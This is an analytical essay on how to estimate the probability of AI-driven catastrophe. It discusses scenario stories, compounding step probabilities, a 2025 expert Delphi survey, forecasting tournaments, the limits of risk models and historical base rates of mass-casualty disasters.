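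A detailed story can also help an attacker. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that he and his associates had become aware of biological and chemical weapons because their enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. A public scenario can discuss failures of hospital planning or unclear lines of command at length, but it should leave out the steps for making a pathogen, since readers don't need them to judge whether an epidemic would overwhelm hospitals.

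### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, defends a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is sound, but people can abuse it by inventing ever larger disasters, so a proposed disaster needs a plausible mechanism before its size counts for much.

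The complaint about distraction also requires evidence that people or institutions pay less attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They measured participants' concerns after showing them news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits.

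Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which were a much greater concern to them. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must reduce concern about biased software. But the experiments measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they could not show what years of coverage might do.

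They also couldn't show how governments and funders behave. Research money spent on one project can't be spent on another, even though people can worry about both problems at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument would mean tracking grants, staff and parliamentary time as well as public opinion.

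Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from AI's faults. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT increased investment, which then increased concern about rapid development. Even if fear did attract money, regulators wouldn't necessarily neglect discrimination or fraud.

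Critics have a better case when they object to which futures get described. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes a concern that people who study only the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the much likelier futures in which those outcomes don't happen. This concern applies less to stories about harm short of extinction, because many of their early steps, such as careless use of risk scores, cause harm even if the catastrophe never happens.

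### Multiplying the steps

A story that feels convincing can have a very low probability once someone multiplies its steps. If a scenario has six steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole is:

0.5⁶ = 1 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 percent

But there may be many such scenarios. If there are 20 and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

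1 − (63 ÷ 64)²⁰ ≈ 27 percent

So a person can doubt each story and still be seriously worried about the whole set. But the 27 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions.

| Assumption | One scenario | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each step 50% likely, everything independent | 1.6% | 27% |
| All 20 scenarios share three of their six steps | 1.6% | 12% |
| All 20 share five steps | 1.6% | 3% |
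| Each step 40% likely, everything independent | 0.4% | 8% |
| Each step 60% likely, everything independent | 4.7% | 62% |

If all the scenarios require the same government to fail, for example, they are largely variations on one scenario, and counting them as 20 separate chances exaggerates the danger. The last two rows are just as troubling, because few people could say whether a step such as "the courts fail to stop it" is 40 or 60 percent likely, yet that difference moves the total from 8 percent to 62 percent.

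Steps within a scenario can also depend on one another, which usually makes the scenario more likely. Suppose a country is equally likely to be fragile or robust, and each step is 80 percent likely in a fragile country and 20 percent likely in a robust one. Each step is still 50 percent likely on average, but the chance of all six happening is about 13 percent, eight times as high as if the steps were independent. With 20 such scenarios, the chance of at least one is about 50 percent, which is the chance that the country is fragile. Finding out how well its institutions work would be more useful than adding another scenario.

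The American forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in a famous forecast in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, though that alone doesn't prove 2 percent was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, and a flat 50 percent for every stage doesn't account for this.

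*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most current risk models treat the steps leading to harm as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Accounting for such links is difficult because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with 5 steps to 45 with 10 steps.

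### A story about mediocre AI

The 2025 short story "Slopworld 2035" is a useful case because its author explains in a commentary where the ideas came from and why the story probably won't come true. In the story, AI never becomes smarter than people. A company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot that designs cheap, badly planned buildings, and other industries follow. Experts lose their jobs and influence, services break down, and an official eventually connects an AI warning system to the nuclear launch system, where the software misidentifies balloons as missiles.

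| Step | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations replace skilled people with software that does the job worse | An American eating-disorder charity planned to replace its helpline with a chatbot, which gave dieting advice; the charity withdrew it | Supported, on a small scale |
| Companies hide how much work people still do | Reviewers in India checked many purchases at Amazon's supposedly automatic shops | Supported |
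| Whole professions disappear and lose their skills | Some doctors did worse without AI after getting used to it, but no profession has vanished | Partly supported for skills, unsupported for professions |
| Technology companies control politics and the media so fully that opposition fails | AI is unpopular, unions have won limits on it and states have passed laws | Unsupported |
| Air traffic control, power and deliveries fail because the experts have gone | Shared software has caused short failures; nobody has dismissed 90 percent of air traffic controllers | Largely unsupported |
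| A government lets AI launch nuclear weapons | Several nuclear powers have promised human control | Unsupported |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | False alarms have happened, but people caught them | Possible, but it depends on the step before |

The first steps describe things that have happened, but the catastrophe depends on the later ones. This pattern makes a detailed story persuasive, because a reader who recognises the chatbot and the hidden workers may also trust the part about the nuclear launch system. The author warns that fiction encourages people to accept what they read and has to present one outcome as if it had happened.

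The story also assumes that AI progress slows down in most fields, so companies sell poor systems as good ones. AI has instead improved rapidly since 2025, which makes some of the replacements in the story less foolish. But people can still trust better software more than they should, and the author argues that the problem remains as long as people's confidence in AI grows faster than its abilities.

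This version of the danger also doesn't require AI to have bad goals. A helpful system can cause a disaster if an official gives it a job that it does badly. The story's most practical lesson is sound however unlikely the nuclear ending is. An organisation should test whether it could still do its work without the software before it dismisses the people who know how to do it.

### What 272 experts estimated

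Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities rather than stories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them.

The participants came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The researchers directly invited 826 people, including some whom other participants had suggested, and 163 of them took part. The others joined through an open form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than experts who don't.

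Participants rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible and affordable efforts to reduce them.

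The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

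Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With ordinary policy mitigations, they still gave five risks at least a 10 percent chance, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment. They put none of the 24 below 5 percent.

Combining these figures would be a mistake. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them this way, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably linked. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

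### Why these figures don't settle the question

The survey's "business as usual" assumption held protections roughly constant but allowed AI to keep improving. The researchers chose a five-year period partly because it was long enough for big changes in AI's abilities or use. A participant who gave weapons a 21 percent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of models from 2029. Some of the progress that participants expected had already happened by December 2026, so some of the AI they were imagining now exists, but nobody knows how much.

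The severity scale was also broad, since financial loss alone could make an outcome catastrophic. The researchers first planned a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year.

Applying the survey to existing AI requires estimating what share of the danger comes from systems that already exist, and what share of that would reach society scale. If the shares were a half and a third, the 21 percent for weapons would fall to 3.5 percent. If both were 10 percent, it would fall to 0.2 percent, and if they were 80 and 60 percent, to about 10 percent. The survey doesn't show which of these is closest.

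Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures, but for larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance, by 2030, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least about 800 million people. Their own threshold for deaths was 1 million. Both results could be right, because disasters that kill a million people are much more common than ones that kill hundreds of millions.

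Estimates also differ widely between groups of forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.4 percent.

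Superforecasters' records are a reason to take the lower figures seriously, but those records come mainly from events that happen often enough to check. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so neither group has a record of predicting them. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent.

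### What risk models can and can't do

Formal risk models are meant to replace such overall impressions with estimates for each step. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how well this works for AI. They focused on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some cases where people lose control of AI. Even in cybersecurity, which has the best data, incident reports often omit whether the attackers used AI.

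The biggest problem is that nobody can check a model's final estimate. An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to test an AI risk model against. A model with hundreds of carefully estimated parts may therefore look accurate without being so. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether more complexity was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

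Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so their totals may be too low. Most describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. These errors can make a total too high or too low, and readers can't tell from a precise-looking result which error is larger.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions. If one protection ranks above another in all of them, that is useful even when their estimates of the total danger differ. A hospital regulator can see that testing paper records would help without knowing whether a shared failure has a 1 or a 5 percent chance of causing mass deaths.

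The history of nuclear safety supports this approach. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of serious accidents at American nuclear power plants. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a small leak through a stuck valve and mistakes by operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, so its account of how accidents happen was more useful than its estimates of their probability.

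### Starting from the disasters that already happen

Another approach estimates the likelihood from history instead of from a story. Since 1900, at least a dozen wars, famines and campaigns of mass killing have each caused more than a million deaths, or about one a decade. If existing AI made such disasters 5 percent more frequent, it would add roughly a 1 in 20 chance of one more per decade. A 1 percent increase would add a chance of about 1 in 100.

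Nobody has measured either percentage, and AI might prevent some disasters by improving harvest forecasts or exposing a false report. The count also leaves out regimes that take away people's freedom but kill fewer than a million. But this calculation doesn't depend on AI causing a world war by itself, and it avoids adding up the chances of overlapping scenarios. It also shows why a small effect could matter. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 1,000 a decade. A 1 in 100 chance per decade of an extra disaster with a million deaths would be ten times as high, and such a disaster would kill far more people than most reactor accidents.
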